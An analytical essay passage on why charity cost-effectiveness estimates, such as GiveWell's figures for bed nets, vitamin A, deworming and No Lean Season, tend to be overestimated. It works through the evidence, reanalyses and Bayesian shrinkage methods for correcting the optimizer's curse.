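Sinick's explanation was that a programme can fall short in many ways, each of them unlikely or minor. Other organisations might have supplied the nets anyway. The health workers who hand them out might otherwise have done something more valuable. The five trials that found fewer deaths might share a hidden flaw, or researchers might have missed unpublished trials that found no effect. Mosquitoes might start biting during the day. He had judged each such problem he came across very unlikely to matter and forgotten about it, without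 noticing how many he had dismissed.

Small losses can compound into a large one. If each of ten independent problems removes 7% of a programme's benefit, 48% of the benefit remains (0.93^10), and a cost of $1,600 per life becomes about $3,300. The expected benefit is the same if each problem instead has a 7% chance of eliminating the benefit. An analyst could reasonably call any one of these problems minor, but leaving out all ten overstates the benefit by a factor of about two.

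The result depends on the problems being independent. If all ten 7% chances of failure had a single cause, such as the collapse of a health ministry, either all ten failures would happen or none would, and 93% of the expected benefit would remain. The result also depends on the absence of small gains. Ten gains of 7% alongside the ten losses would leave 95% of the benefit.

GiveWell's simplified model for Uganda includes factors like these. Together, its adjustments for unmodelled effects, the charity itself and funging leave 89% of the original benefit, because the upward adjustments offset most of the downward ones.

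Other adjustments can be much larger. In January 2023 GiveWell made a $71.5 million grant for vitamin A supplements, and a reader later entered its budget into a copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. The cost per life saved came to about $260 before any adjustments. Discounting the trials for possible flaws, and for differences between the people in them and the people who would now get the supplements, raised it to $770. The remaining adjustments raised it to $1,450. GiveWell explains that such discounts are needed partly because most of the trials are 30 to 40 years old, and infectious disease and vitamin A deficiency were more common then. The reader noted that most rough calculations used to claim better results than GiveWell's top charities stop at the equivalent of the unadjusted $260.

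Even $1,450 is probably too low, and the reader warned of possible mistakes in the calculation. At that cost, the grant would save about 49,000 lives. But the running totals that GiveWell published in July 2023 and updated in February 2024 imply that all its grants to top charities in the year to January 2023 would save about 56,000 lives, for roughly $260 million. The other $190 million would then save only 7,000 lives, at about $27,000 each. GiveWell's average for its vitamin A grants that year was $4,000 per life in the first version and $5,000 in the second.

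### Whether the search was one-sided

One reader asked Sinick whether he had looked for ways a programme could turn out better than expected. Sinick said he had made no concerted effort, but knew of no compelling examples and would welcome suggestions. He added that estimates of lives saved had so far consistently fallen, so one should expect them to keep falling.

This answer is weaker than it looks because there had been only a few revisions, one of them Sinick's own. If the people who made them were mainly looking for bad news, the revisions are also poor evidence that bad news is more common. There had also been good news. The total cost per net had fallen in 2012, and Mather had already suggested counting deaths among older people, which GiveWell later did.

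Sinick also described a roughly tenfold increase, but he was comparing the cost of VillageReach's vaccine deliveries with GiveWell's later figure for AMF's nets. He connected the two by citing GiveWell's conclusion that AMF had been the better choice all along. That conclusion was about the degree of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that VillageReach had cost more than $2,300 per life saved.

GiveWell's later revisions raised some cost-effectiveness estimates and lowered others. The first seven changes to the bed net model in a 2023 GiveWell changelog together raised the estimate for the Democratic Republic of Congo from 9.9 to 14.1 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and the one for Guinea from 17.3 to 22.4 times. GiveWell now considers New Incentives, the Nigerian vaccination charity, about twice as cost-effective as it first thought. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the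 estimated cost per life saved by vitamin A supplementation fell from $5,843 in August 2024 to $2,523 that December, when GiveWell was using a newer version of its model and funding a longer period. In Adamawa State, Nigeria, it rose from $6,600 to $9,648 over the same months. GiveWell also found that it had underestimated how many people would get nets elsewhere, which cut its cost-effectiveness estimates for net grants by 20% to 25%.

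Still, Sinick had reasons beyond his own search to expect bad news. People who promote a programme tend to be optimistic about it, and when several options have uncertain estimates, the one with the highest estimate is usually overestimated.

Another reply to Sinick was that counting lives saved per dollar leaves out some of the good a donation does. Someone whose life is saved goes on to work and support others, and the economic benefits may compound over generations. The person who made this argument had come to think that donations did far more good than they had first thought, whether saving a life cost $2,000 or $20,000. Sinick agreed that such effects could be very significant.

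The reply is right that a rising cost per life doesn't prove that donors achieve less than they once believed. GiveWell now counts later income as well as deaths averted. But if the wider benefits come from the people whose lives the programme saves, halving the number of lives saved also halves those benefits. Effects that compound over generations are also much harder to check than the number of nets in use, so an estimate that depends mainly on them is more prone to the kind of error Sinick described.

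### What caused the rise

The clearest evidence of overestimation comes from June 2012, when AMF put the cost of saving a life at $100 to $500 and GiveWell put it at $1,700 for the same nets, between 3 and 17 times as much. Because the two estimates were made at the same time, inflation and falling disease rates cannot explain the difference.

Net prices explain very little of the later rise in GiveWell's own estimates since 2012, though they can explain all of the increase from $4,500 to $5,500 since 2020. A net cost $5.54 in 2012, about $4.50 in 2020 and about $6 in the latest figures. Dividing each estimated cost per life saved by the price of a net gives about 310 nets per life in early 2012, 555 in 2013, 1,000 for the 2020 grants and a little over 900 for those of 2022 to 2024.

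The estimated number of nets needed to save a life rose by a factor of 1.8 between early 2012 and the end of 2013. That is too short a time for malaria to have declined much or for AMF to have run out of good places to work. The problem Sinick found accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the allowance for insecticide resistance accounts for 1.25. The allowance partly reflected a real change, since resistance develops over years, but GiveWell had previously left resistance out of its estimate.

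Funging accounts for another factor of 1.3. In GiveWell's worked example from its 2020 grants, $4,500 buys about 1,000 nets in Guinea, which save 1.3 lives before the adjustment for other funders and 1.0 after it. In 2013 Sinick listed a similar effect among the small factors that the estimate for AMF left out. It turned out to reduce the benefit by more than 20%, rather than 7%.

From early 2012 to the latest figures, the cost per life including overheads rose by a factor of 3.2. Earlier omissions explain a factor of about 2.3, or 1.9 if all insecticide resistance counts as a change in the world rather than an omission. More expensive nets explain a factor of 1.1. A factor of about 1.3 remains for everything else, including lower death rates, less promising locations and later changes to the model. These figures are rough because the estimates cover different countries and GiveWell changed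 several things at once.

Falling disease rates must have raised the cost somewhat. If the number of children dying of malaria in a region falls by a third, the cost of saving a life there rises by half. The published averages do not show how much of the remaining factor of 1.3 came from falling disease rates.

The effect of using up the best opportunities is just as hard to isolate. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first, and it has far more money to give than when VillageReach was its top charity. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* predicts that its grants will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But the published cost per life has not risen since 2022. It fell from $5,000 for the 2022 grants to $4,000 for those of 2022 to 2024 for preventive malaria medicine, and from $5,000 to $4,500 for vaccination incentives. These averages cover only the grants GiveWell chose to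 make, so they can stay level as good opportunities become scarcer if GiveWell keeps turning down the worse ones.

Comparing the same programme in the same country removes some of these difficulties. In March 2020 GiveWell estimated that malaria medicine saved a life for $2,000 in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. In 2024 its estimates were about $3,300 for Burkina Faso and $4,700 for Chad. The cost of treating a child in Burkina Faso had risen from $6 to nearly $11, which is enough to explain the increase there. Treatment had also become more expensive in Chad, yet the estimated cost per life fell by about 40%, so GiveWell must have changed its view of how many deaths the medicine prevents there. Results from the programmes would be a better test of such estimates. In 2026 GiveWell presented such a check on AMF's nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

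## Estimates that rest on one or a few trials

After GiveWell found the errors behind DCP2's figure of $3.41 per DALY, it still recommended deworming charities, mainly because of evidence that children treated for worms earn more as adults. Nearly all of that evidence comes from one experiment in Kenya. An estimate that uses the result can be wrong by a large factor even if the calculations are correct, because the result may be a fluke or may hold only for that place and time.

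### The Kenyan trial

In 1998 a non-governmental organisation began a deworming programme at 75 primary schools, with over 32,000 pupils, in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. More than 90% of children there had worms, and over a third had a moderate or heavy infection. The organisation could not afford to start everywhere at once, so it split the schools into three groups of 25, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. To form the groups, it listed the schools by area and enrolment and assigned every third school to the same group. This method isn't strictly random, but David Roodman, an adviser to GiveWell, found no substantial imbalance between the groups.

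The trial compares the 50 schools that started deworming early with the 25 that started late, whose pupils had an average of 2.41 fewer years of treatment. Every school eventually got the drugs, so there is no comparison group that was never treated. In the first two years, absenteeism at the early schools fell by a quarter. Infections also fell among untreated children at the same schools and at other schools within 4 km, presumably because treated children passed on fewer worms.

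The researchers then followed about 7,500 of the pupils into adulthood. *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2020) combines surveys from roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment began. People from the early schools spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. If deworming had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance in between one in twenty and one in ten such trials. Total earnings were 7% higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the gains went to men and to people who had been over 12 at the start. Since the drugs cost less than a dollar per child per year, even far smaller gains would make deworming well worth the money. The researchers estimate an annual return of 37% on conservative assumptions.

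Later results from the trial still look good. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that under-five mortality was 22% lower among the children of people from the early schools. But all these results come from the same 75 schools. If the early schools happened to serve slightly better-off families, that difference would bias every follow-up.

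### The reanalysis

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) pays researchers to re-examine influential studies, and the deworming paper was one of the first nominated. A team from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine wrote two papers re-examining it. As the Center for Global Development explains, the first was a "pure replication", which checks whether the original data and code produce the published results. The second analysed the data in other ways.

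The replication, which was much more thorough than a similar check GiveWell tried in 2012, found several errors. According to GiveWell, the most important was in the code for estimating how deworming at one school affected pupils at others nearby. The code counted only the 12 nearest schools, and correcting it substantially changed the estimates of these spillovers.

With the code corrected, the estimated spillover on schools 3 to 6 km away was no longer statistically significant. The replication team still included it when calculating the total effect on attendance, which made the total very uncertain. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014), in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*, objected that this added enough noise to obscure a clear effect. Leaving out the distant schools does give a more precise estimate, but of a narrower effect than the original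 paper had tried to measure.

The second paper changed the definition of treatment, split the data into subsamples and concluded that the evidence for better attendance was weak. The original researchers replied that, for some schools, the paper had counted months before the drugs arrived as months of treatment. *The Guardian* ran a headline reporting that deworming had been "debunked", as Ozier (2021) recounts in *Replication Redux*.

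The coding error has little direct effect on the adult income result, which comes from later surveys and a comparison of early schools with late ones. That comparison does not depend on how many neighbouring schools the original code counted. If deworming also protected pupils at nearby late schools, the comparison would understate the benefit. The dispute over attendance matters more, because better schooling is one of the few plausible reasons why taking deworming pills in childhood would raise earnings 20 years later.

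Evidence can also be weak for other reasons. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes several reviews of short-run deworming trials that found no average effect on nutrition or education, and another that found a gain in weight. Their latest estimates of the weight gain are nearly identical, at 0.11 kg (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24) in one review and 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24) in the other. Only the first interval includes zero, so nearly the same small gain can count as "no effect" or "an effect". Children known to be infected benefit substantially, but mass programmes also treat many children who have few worms or none.

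Evidence from elsewhere has not settled the matter. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, the original researchers' defence of deworming, cites a trial in Uganda in which children with more years of treatment scored 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on literacy and numeracy tests seven to eight years later. These gains are no longer statistically significant in *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, which uses all the Ugandan test data from 2010 to 2015.

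### Keeping 13% of the effect

GiveWell combines the Kenyan results for earnings and consumption into an average gain of about 11%, then keeps only 13% of that gain. What it calls a replicability adjustment is its best guess at how much of the effect would appear if someone could run a perfect version of the experiment again under the same conditions.

Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that, before looking at the long-run results, GiveWell would have expected deworming to raise adult income by about 1%, given its modest effects on health and schooling. The trial found an increase of about 11%. GiveWell moved slightly towards the trial's figure and settled on 1.4%, which is 13% of the increase the trial found.

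GiveWell's prior expectation played a larger role than the word "discount" suggests. Moving from 1% to 1.4% when the trial's result implied 11% gives the trial about 4% of the weight and the prior expectation 96%. At those weights, a trial that found no effect would still have left the estimate at almost 1%. This is a rough reading, because GiveWell combined several informal methods, but it shows that an estimate "based on" a randomised trial can depend mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

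The replicability adjustment accounts only for what a repeat of the experiment in the same place would find. Worms were unusually common in Busia at the time, partly because of El Niño, so GiveWell makes further deductions for programmes in areas with fewer worms. McGuire, Plant and Dupret calculate in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* that, in the 2022 model for one large charity, the adjustments for worm levels, years of treatment and the share of children among those treated removed 90% of the remaining effect. This left a little over 1% of the effect measured in Kenya. Deworming still looked cost-effective because the pills are so cheap.

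### Two outside reviews in 2022

GiveWell's model assumed that the rise in income began eight years after treatment and stayed the same for 40 years. The Happier Lives Institute, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to increase happiness, noticed that the gain in the Kenyan data shrank from one survey to the next. The overall fall between year 10 and year 20 was equivalent to 12% a year. Assuming the same rate of decline over the 40 years cut the total benefit by 60%, enough to put nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended below its bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

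In conversation, GiveWell told the institute that it had a strong prior belief in a constant effect and that the 87% discount already made the estimate conservative. The institute saw no grounds for a strong belief that contradicted the only long-run data available. It also thought that an analyst who finds a specific error should correct it, not assume that a general discount already covers it. The institute argued that if beliefs determine nearly the whole result, GiveWell should say so plainly.

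In his public reply, Cohen accepted that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight, but disputed the size of the decline. The institute had started its declining curve at the average of the three surveys. If the effect falls over time, it must start above that average, and using the 10-year result would roughly double the starting value.

Cohen also doubted that the surveys could establish a decline. Their estimates are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals, and they did not measure exactly the same thing. Many participants were still in school at the 10-year survey. The 15-year survey was the first to count farming profits, which helps explain why average earnings in the comparison group jumped from $330 to $1,165. By the 20-year survey, that group's average earnings had reached $2,133, but its consumption appeared to have fallen.

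Cohen argued that changing the general discount along with the evidence is not arbitrary. Suppose an analyst expects an effect of 0.5, give or take 0.25, and a study finds 10, give or take 1. Weighting each figure by its precision (one divided by the square of its margin) gives an estimate of about 1.1, or 11% of the study's result. If the study had found 5, the estimate would be about 0.8, or 15%. A smaller study result lowers the final estimate, but by proportionally less, because a less surprising result needs a smaller discount.

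GiveWell later applied this reasoning to each survey separately.

| Years after treatment | Measured effect on log income | Share GiveWell kept | Resulting gain in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

A measured decline of 12% a year shrinks to about 2% a year, because GiveWell's expectation of a constant 1% effect outweighs the measurements in all three rows. Extending this slower decline over a working life lowers the total benefit by 19%. GiveWell thought it equally likely that the effect really declines and that it is constant but was measured noisily all three times, so it cut its estimate by 10%. It based its expectation of a constant effect on a quick review of ten other studies of childhood conditions or programmes. Three suggested that effects shrink, two suggested that they grow, and five gave mixed results.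 In February 2023 the Happier Lives Institute accepted that a higher starting value was reasonable and that the reduction would be 10% to 30%, not 60% to 70%.

Another charity evaluator, SoGive, spent about 200 hours on deworming and lowered GiveWell's estimate of its cost-effectiveness from 12 to 19 times that of cash to between 6 and 10 times. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues thought the 87% discount was reasonable given the statistical uncertainty. Their main concern was that some of the gains might have come at other workers' expense. People from the early schools worked fewer hours in farming, which pays badly. If deworming made them only slightly more productive, they might have taken better-paid jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

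Displacement of this kind would cause a trial's result to overstate the total gain in income. If two workers are competing for two jobs, one paying $110 and the other $100, and deworming only decides who gets the better job, the dewormed worker earns 10% more but their combined income is unchanged. A perfect repeat of the experiment would give the same 10%, so a discount for the chance that a result won't replicate does not address the problem.

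GiveWell had reduced its estimate by 3% for this possibility. SoGive's allowance lowered the share of the Kenyan effect it kept from 13% to 8.6%. SoGive acknowledged that its figure for displacement relied partly on intuition, including its authors' experience of living in a similar part of Kenya. Smaller changes brought the share to 7.2%. Separately, SoGive deducted 7.7% for the risk that worms become resistant to the drugs, compared with GiveWell's 4%.

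A commenter objected that the evidence fitted other explanations just as well. Dewormed workers might have moved away or started businesses, and their extra spending might have created jobs for others. SoGive replied that it would have made a much larger cut if it had considered displacement the most likely explanation. It thought only that other workers probably lost more than they gained, by a wider margin than GiveWell had allowed for. SoGive came to this view because deworming led to only small gains in health and schooling, which do make a large gain in productivity hard to believe. But GiveWell expected only a 1% rise in income for the same reason, so an extra cut for displacement risks counting the same doubt twice.

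McGuire and colleagues found a second long-run study, from China, that GiveWell had not used. Averaging its result with the Kenyan one raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 22%, while a rough adjustment for differences between the two settings lowered it by 22%. In March 2024 GiveWell still thought deworming was likely cost-effective in places where few people had been treated before, such as parts of Nigeria and Pakistan. It was unsure about Kenya and India, where worms had become less common.

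### No Lean Season

A new trial of deworming's effect on income would take decades. But a repeat trial of No Lean Season, a programme in Bangladesh, took only a few months, and the result led GiveWell to stop recommending the programme within a year.

In northern Bangladesh, farm work dries up and food prices rise in the weeks before the main harvest. Many families send someone to work elsewhere, but some cannot afford the journey. The charity Evidence Action offered them small interest-free loans to cover it. About 35% of households sent a migrant without the offer, and the offer raised that share by 25 to 40 percentage points in trials in 2008 and 2014. A trial in 2013 failed, possibly because of political violence that year.

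GiveWell recommended No Lean Season in November 2017, estimating that it was about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It assumed that the programme would increase migration by 80% as much as the most successful arm of the 2014 trial had. That autumn Evidence Action expanded the programme from 16,268 households to 158,155 and ran another trial, which found no effect on migration and no significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell then lowered the 80% to 40%, which halved its estimate, according to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. In 2018 GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that the programme should no longer be a top charity.

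Evidence Action tried again that year. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts, which is 30% to 48% of the effect in the pilots. GiveWell's revised guess of 40% falls within that range. The loans had no effect in neighbouring districts that were new to the programme, although the households there looked similar. Evidence Action also had to end its relationship with the partner that ran the programme, and it decided not to rebuild No Lean Season.

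Mitchell and colleagues trace much of the shrinkage to the loan officers. A loan helps most when it goes to a family that would otherwise have stayed at home. The officers could not tell for certain which families these were, and their employer judged them by the number of loans they made. Families already planning to migrate were the safest customers. In 2018, just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered getting one, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. The researchers estimate that, among households willing to take a loan, officers tried almost twice as hard to reach those that would have migrated anyway as those that needed the money to go.

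The researchers also tested whether there were so many migrants that they competed for the same jobs. In areas where most villages had loans, they left some villages without them. Migration from those villages rose slightly, so at least in this programme, the extra migrants did not crowd others out.

Other programmes' effects have shrunk in similar ways. Mitchell and colleagues list examples from education, public health, early childhood programmes and microfinance. They cite DellaVigna and Linos (2022) on "nudges", small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, as an example of effects that diminish at scale and of early tests that target the people most likely to respond. They also cite Vivalt (2020), which found across many kinds of development programme that larger ones tend to have smaller effects. This does not prove that growth itself weakens a programme, since large programmes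 may differ from small ones in other ways. But No Lean Season's effect shrank in the original districts too, so moving to less promising places cannot fully explain its decline.

Staff have less discretion when handing out pills in schools than when marketing loans, so deworming may lose less of its effect in the same way. Its main problem in new places is that children there start with fewer worms.

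### What a discount can and cannot fix

A subjective discount can stop a donor from trusting a surprising result from one trial as much as a consistent result from many. GiveWell takes the measured effect of preventive malaria medicine more or less at face value because several well-conducted trials agree, but it keeps only 13% of the measured effect of deworming. Without some difference in discounts, its recommendations would favour programmes with the weakest evidence.

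Choosing the size of the discount is harder. GiveWell cut the pilot effect of No Lean Season by 20%, based on an educated guess without a formal calculation, and should have cut it by more than half. McGuire and colleagues point out that, when adjusting for differences in setting, GiveWell also discounted the income benefits of bed nets less than those of deworming. Yet the evidence for the income benefits of nets came from decades-old DDT spraying campaigns in the Americas and Asia, which differ much more from today's programmes than the 1998 deworming trial in Busia does.

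A discount also doesn't test whether the model has the right structure. Dewormed workers may displace others, for example, or loan officers may favour families that would have migrated anyway, and analysts have to think of such problems before they can adjust for them. When the discount is large, new data barely change the estimate, even if the data are more reliable than the belief behind the discount.

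GiveWell said in December 2023 that it believes the deworming adjustment makes its model more accurate but cannot know, because it never observes the true effect on income. It hopes to learn more about such inputs from follow-up data and from comparing past grants with their results. The deworming researchers in Kenya have begun a fifth survey of people who went to the same 75 schools, which includes detailed questions about consumption.

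## Why the option that looks best is usually overestimated

GiveWell recommended deworming and No Lean Season because trials had measured large effects. Anyone who picks programmes this way will tend to pick ones whose effects were measured too high by chance, even if every trial is sound. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this problem arises whenever someone ranks uncertain options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option will do worse on average than its estimate.

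In a simple illustration, three options are all worth exactly nothing. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is zero, but the average of the highest of the three is 0.85, so someone who always chooses the highest will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

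### Ten equally good charities

Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply, so it helps to measure them on a log10 scale, where a factor of two is about 0.3. Suppose ten charities do equally well per dollar, and an evaluator's estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.3). Any one charity has only a 16% chance of looking more than twice as good as it is, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. The highest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.46 here, so the charity that looks best typically looks about 2.9 times (10^0.46) as good as it is.

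The overestimate grows slowly as more charities are compared. The top charity is overestimated by a factor of 1.8 when three are compared, 4.1 when 30 are compared and 5.7 when 100 are compared. An evaluator who searches harder for good charities without making each estimate more accurate therefore ends up with a more exaggerated figure for the top one.

In this example the donor loses nothing by choosing the charity that looks best, because the charities are equally good. Real options differ in value, and the errors matter less when the differences are larger. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced, with the same errors as before.

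| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures are from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error.

Errors that affect every option equally also do less harm. If GiveWell has overestimated how many malaria deaths are recorded under other causes, all net campaigns will look too good by about the same proportion, and their ranking will hardly change. But the error could still make nets wrongly look better than vitamin A supplements.

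### Rough estimates beside careful ones

The curse results in fewer lives saved when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 programmes, half "grounded" and half "speculative". True effects had the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives per million dollars for grounded programmes and 200 for speculative ones.

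Under these assumptions, the programme with the highest estimate is speculative 93% of the time, and is usually the wrong choice. The best-looking speculative programme has an average estimate of about 390 lives but saves about 80. The best-looking grounded programme has an average estimate of about 190 and saves about 155. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes would save nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the programme with the highest estimate overall.

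This follows partly from the assumption that speculative programmes are no better on average than the others and that their true effects vary no more. If their true effects varied four times as much, the errors would be no larger relative to that variation, and the best speculative programme would usually be the right choice.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of how good such options usually are, held before seeing the estimate. Suppose the true values μ of all the options follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ². Each estimate *V* is the true value plus a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular μ, given the estimate, is proportional to

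exp(−(μ − *m*)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(*V* − μ)² / 2σ²).

The left-hand factor reflects how common that true value is, and the right-hand factor how likely it is to produce the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, whose mean is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives (μ − *m*) / τ² = (*V* − μ) / σ², and solving for μ gives

best guess = *m* + *w*(*V* − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance, which is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between options. With ten equally good charities, *w* is zero and every estimate should shrink all the way to the average. In titotal's simulation, *w* is 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones. Applying these weights removed the average disappointment and led to the best results of any strategy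 titotal tried. When all estimates are equally rough, shrinkage lowers the winner's figure but doesn't change the ranking.

The same formula works on a log10 scale. Suppose the true cost-effectiveness of charities varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of about three, and estimates have errors of the same size. The weight is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A charity that looks 100 times better than a typical one is 2 above the mean on the log scale. Halving that gives 1, so the best guess is that the charity is 10 times better.

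| Typical error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Best guess for a charity that looks 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.8 | 0.8 | 40 times |
| Factor of 3.2 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| Factor of 10 | 0.2 | 2.5 times |

The 10 is a median, so the true multiple is as likely to be above it as below. It has a one-in-four chance of being below 6 and the same chance of being above 17. The mean is higher, at about 14, because the multiple can exceed 10 by much more than it can fall short. A donor who wants to maximise expected good should use the mean.

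The formula doesn't include the number of options compared, so a donor who finds this charity after searching through 400 should expect the same 10 as one who comes across it by chance. This assumes that both know how much charities vary and how rough the estimate is, but donors rarely know either.

### Karnofsky's case against taking estimates literally

Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in August 2011, a month before GiveWell reported the deworming errors. His GiveWell essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, criticises donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever option has the highest product. One of his examples came from Will Crouch, who had argued in 2010 for a deworming charity that spent about 74% of its money on its programmes. Crouch reasoned that even if the charity wasted the rest, DCP2's estimate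 of $3.40 per DALY would only rise to $4.60, which he still considered excellent.

Karnofsky objected that such discounts look cautious but don't depend on how rough the estimate is. A very rough estimate should barely change a donor's mind, so the right discount may be far larger than 26%. The deworming figure did turn out to be far too low, but the cause was spreadsheet errors that neither of them knew about at the time.

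His everyday example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. It gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

Karnofsky applied the weighting derived above to charities. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, had worked it out for him. Suppose a donor's past actions suggest a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X*. The claim gets a weight of 1/(1 + *X*²), so the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1. The adjusted value is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100.

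Karnofsky saw this as an answer to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens enormous harm. In a naive calculation, the stranger can always threaten enough harm to outweigh the threat's improbability.

The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while the claim rose from 10 to 1,000, the adjusted value would rise from 0.1 to 9.9. Karnofsky's formula therefore suits cases where an extreme claim is itself a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Liu (2012) similarly found that when reliability varies enough, the top performers are not the most impressive.

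Karnofsky didn't propose calculating such adjustments for real charities. A prior requires a reference class, and he saw no clear way to choose among deworming charities, health charities and all charitable spending. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He also gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument supported, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

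### Objections to the prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates should move towards a prior. But he argued that the right prior for a case like Pascal's mugging is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a logarithmic scale). He said that log-normal is only an approximation even in global health, since some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that the approximation was reasonable and that most of his argument did not depend on it.

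David Barry, who later worked through GiveWell's deworming spreadsheet, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He supposed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5% of those treating schistosomiasis. A typical one would save a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% of these charities differed by a factor of 10,000, or for $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Barry then realised that he had treated the $100 as exact, when it needed adjusting too. A wider prior increases the gap between top and typical charities, but it also puts more weight on the estimate, so the two effects partly offset each other.

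Jonah Sinick worried about abandoning explicit calculation because, if charities differ by many orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, finding the right order of magnitude matters more than anything else, and intuition often fails to register differences that large. He later moved towards Karnofsky's view after seeing how GiveWell's estimates changed.

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst criticized both Smith and Winkler's solution and Karnofsky's alternative. Muehlhauser had called Smith and Winkler's solution straightforward, but it needs records of many past estimates and measured results, which philanthropists seldom have. The analyst thought Karnofsky's alternative was sensible but not Bayesian, because anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. In the analyst's view, calling an intuition a "Bayesian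 adjustment" makes it sound more rigorous than it is. To show how vague intuitive probabilities can be, the analyst tried to estimate the chance of a far-off technology arriving within a lifetime, and went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before settling on 1 in 1,000.

This is a good reason to distrust any precise discount, but it doesn't justify applying no discount. Taking an estimate at face value means assuming either that it has no error or that charities vary without limit, and both assumptions are much harder to defend than a rough prior. Giving up numbers doesn't help either. As titotal points out, gut feelings also have errors, and ranking options by gut feeling still selects for those errors.

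### Heavy tails

Ord's point about the shape of the prior matters most for the options that look best. With a normal prior, the gap between an estimate and its adjusted value keeps growing as the estimate becomes more extreme. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares this with two priors that have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. The gap levels off under a double-exponential prior. It eventually closes under a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, so the most extreme estimates barely change.

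Applying all three to the log-scale example, with errors of a factor of 3.2 and priors of roughly similar width, gives very different answers.

| How good the charity looks | Normal prior | Double-exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times a typical one | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
| 10,000 times a typical one | 100 times | 2,000 times | 7,400 times |

A donor could hardly tell these priors apart by looking at ordinary charities, but for a charity that looks 10,000 times better than usual, the choice of prior changes the resulting estimate by a factor of 74.

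When true effects have heavy tails, adjusting estimates with a normal prior can make them less accurate than leaving them unadjusted. This happened with the heaviest tails in a simulation in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which concerns A/B tests, in which companies try out changes on random groups of users. A company with thousands of past tests can estimate the prior from its own data. But Burson (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, showed that a few extreme results can dominate the estimated variance of true effects, and that it is often hard to tell whether such results are real or come from faulty data. Charity evaluators have the same problem with far fewer cases. For example, a reader of DCP2's table could not have told whether $3.41 per DALY was an exceptional opportunity or a mistake.

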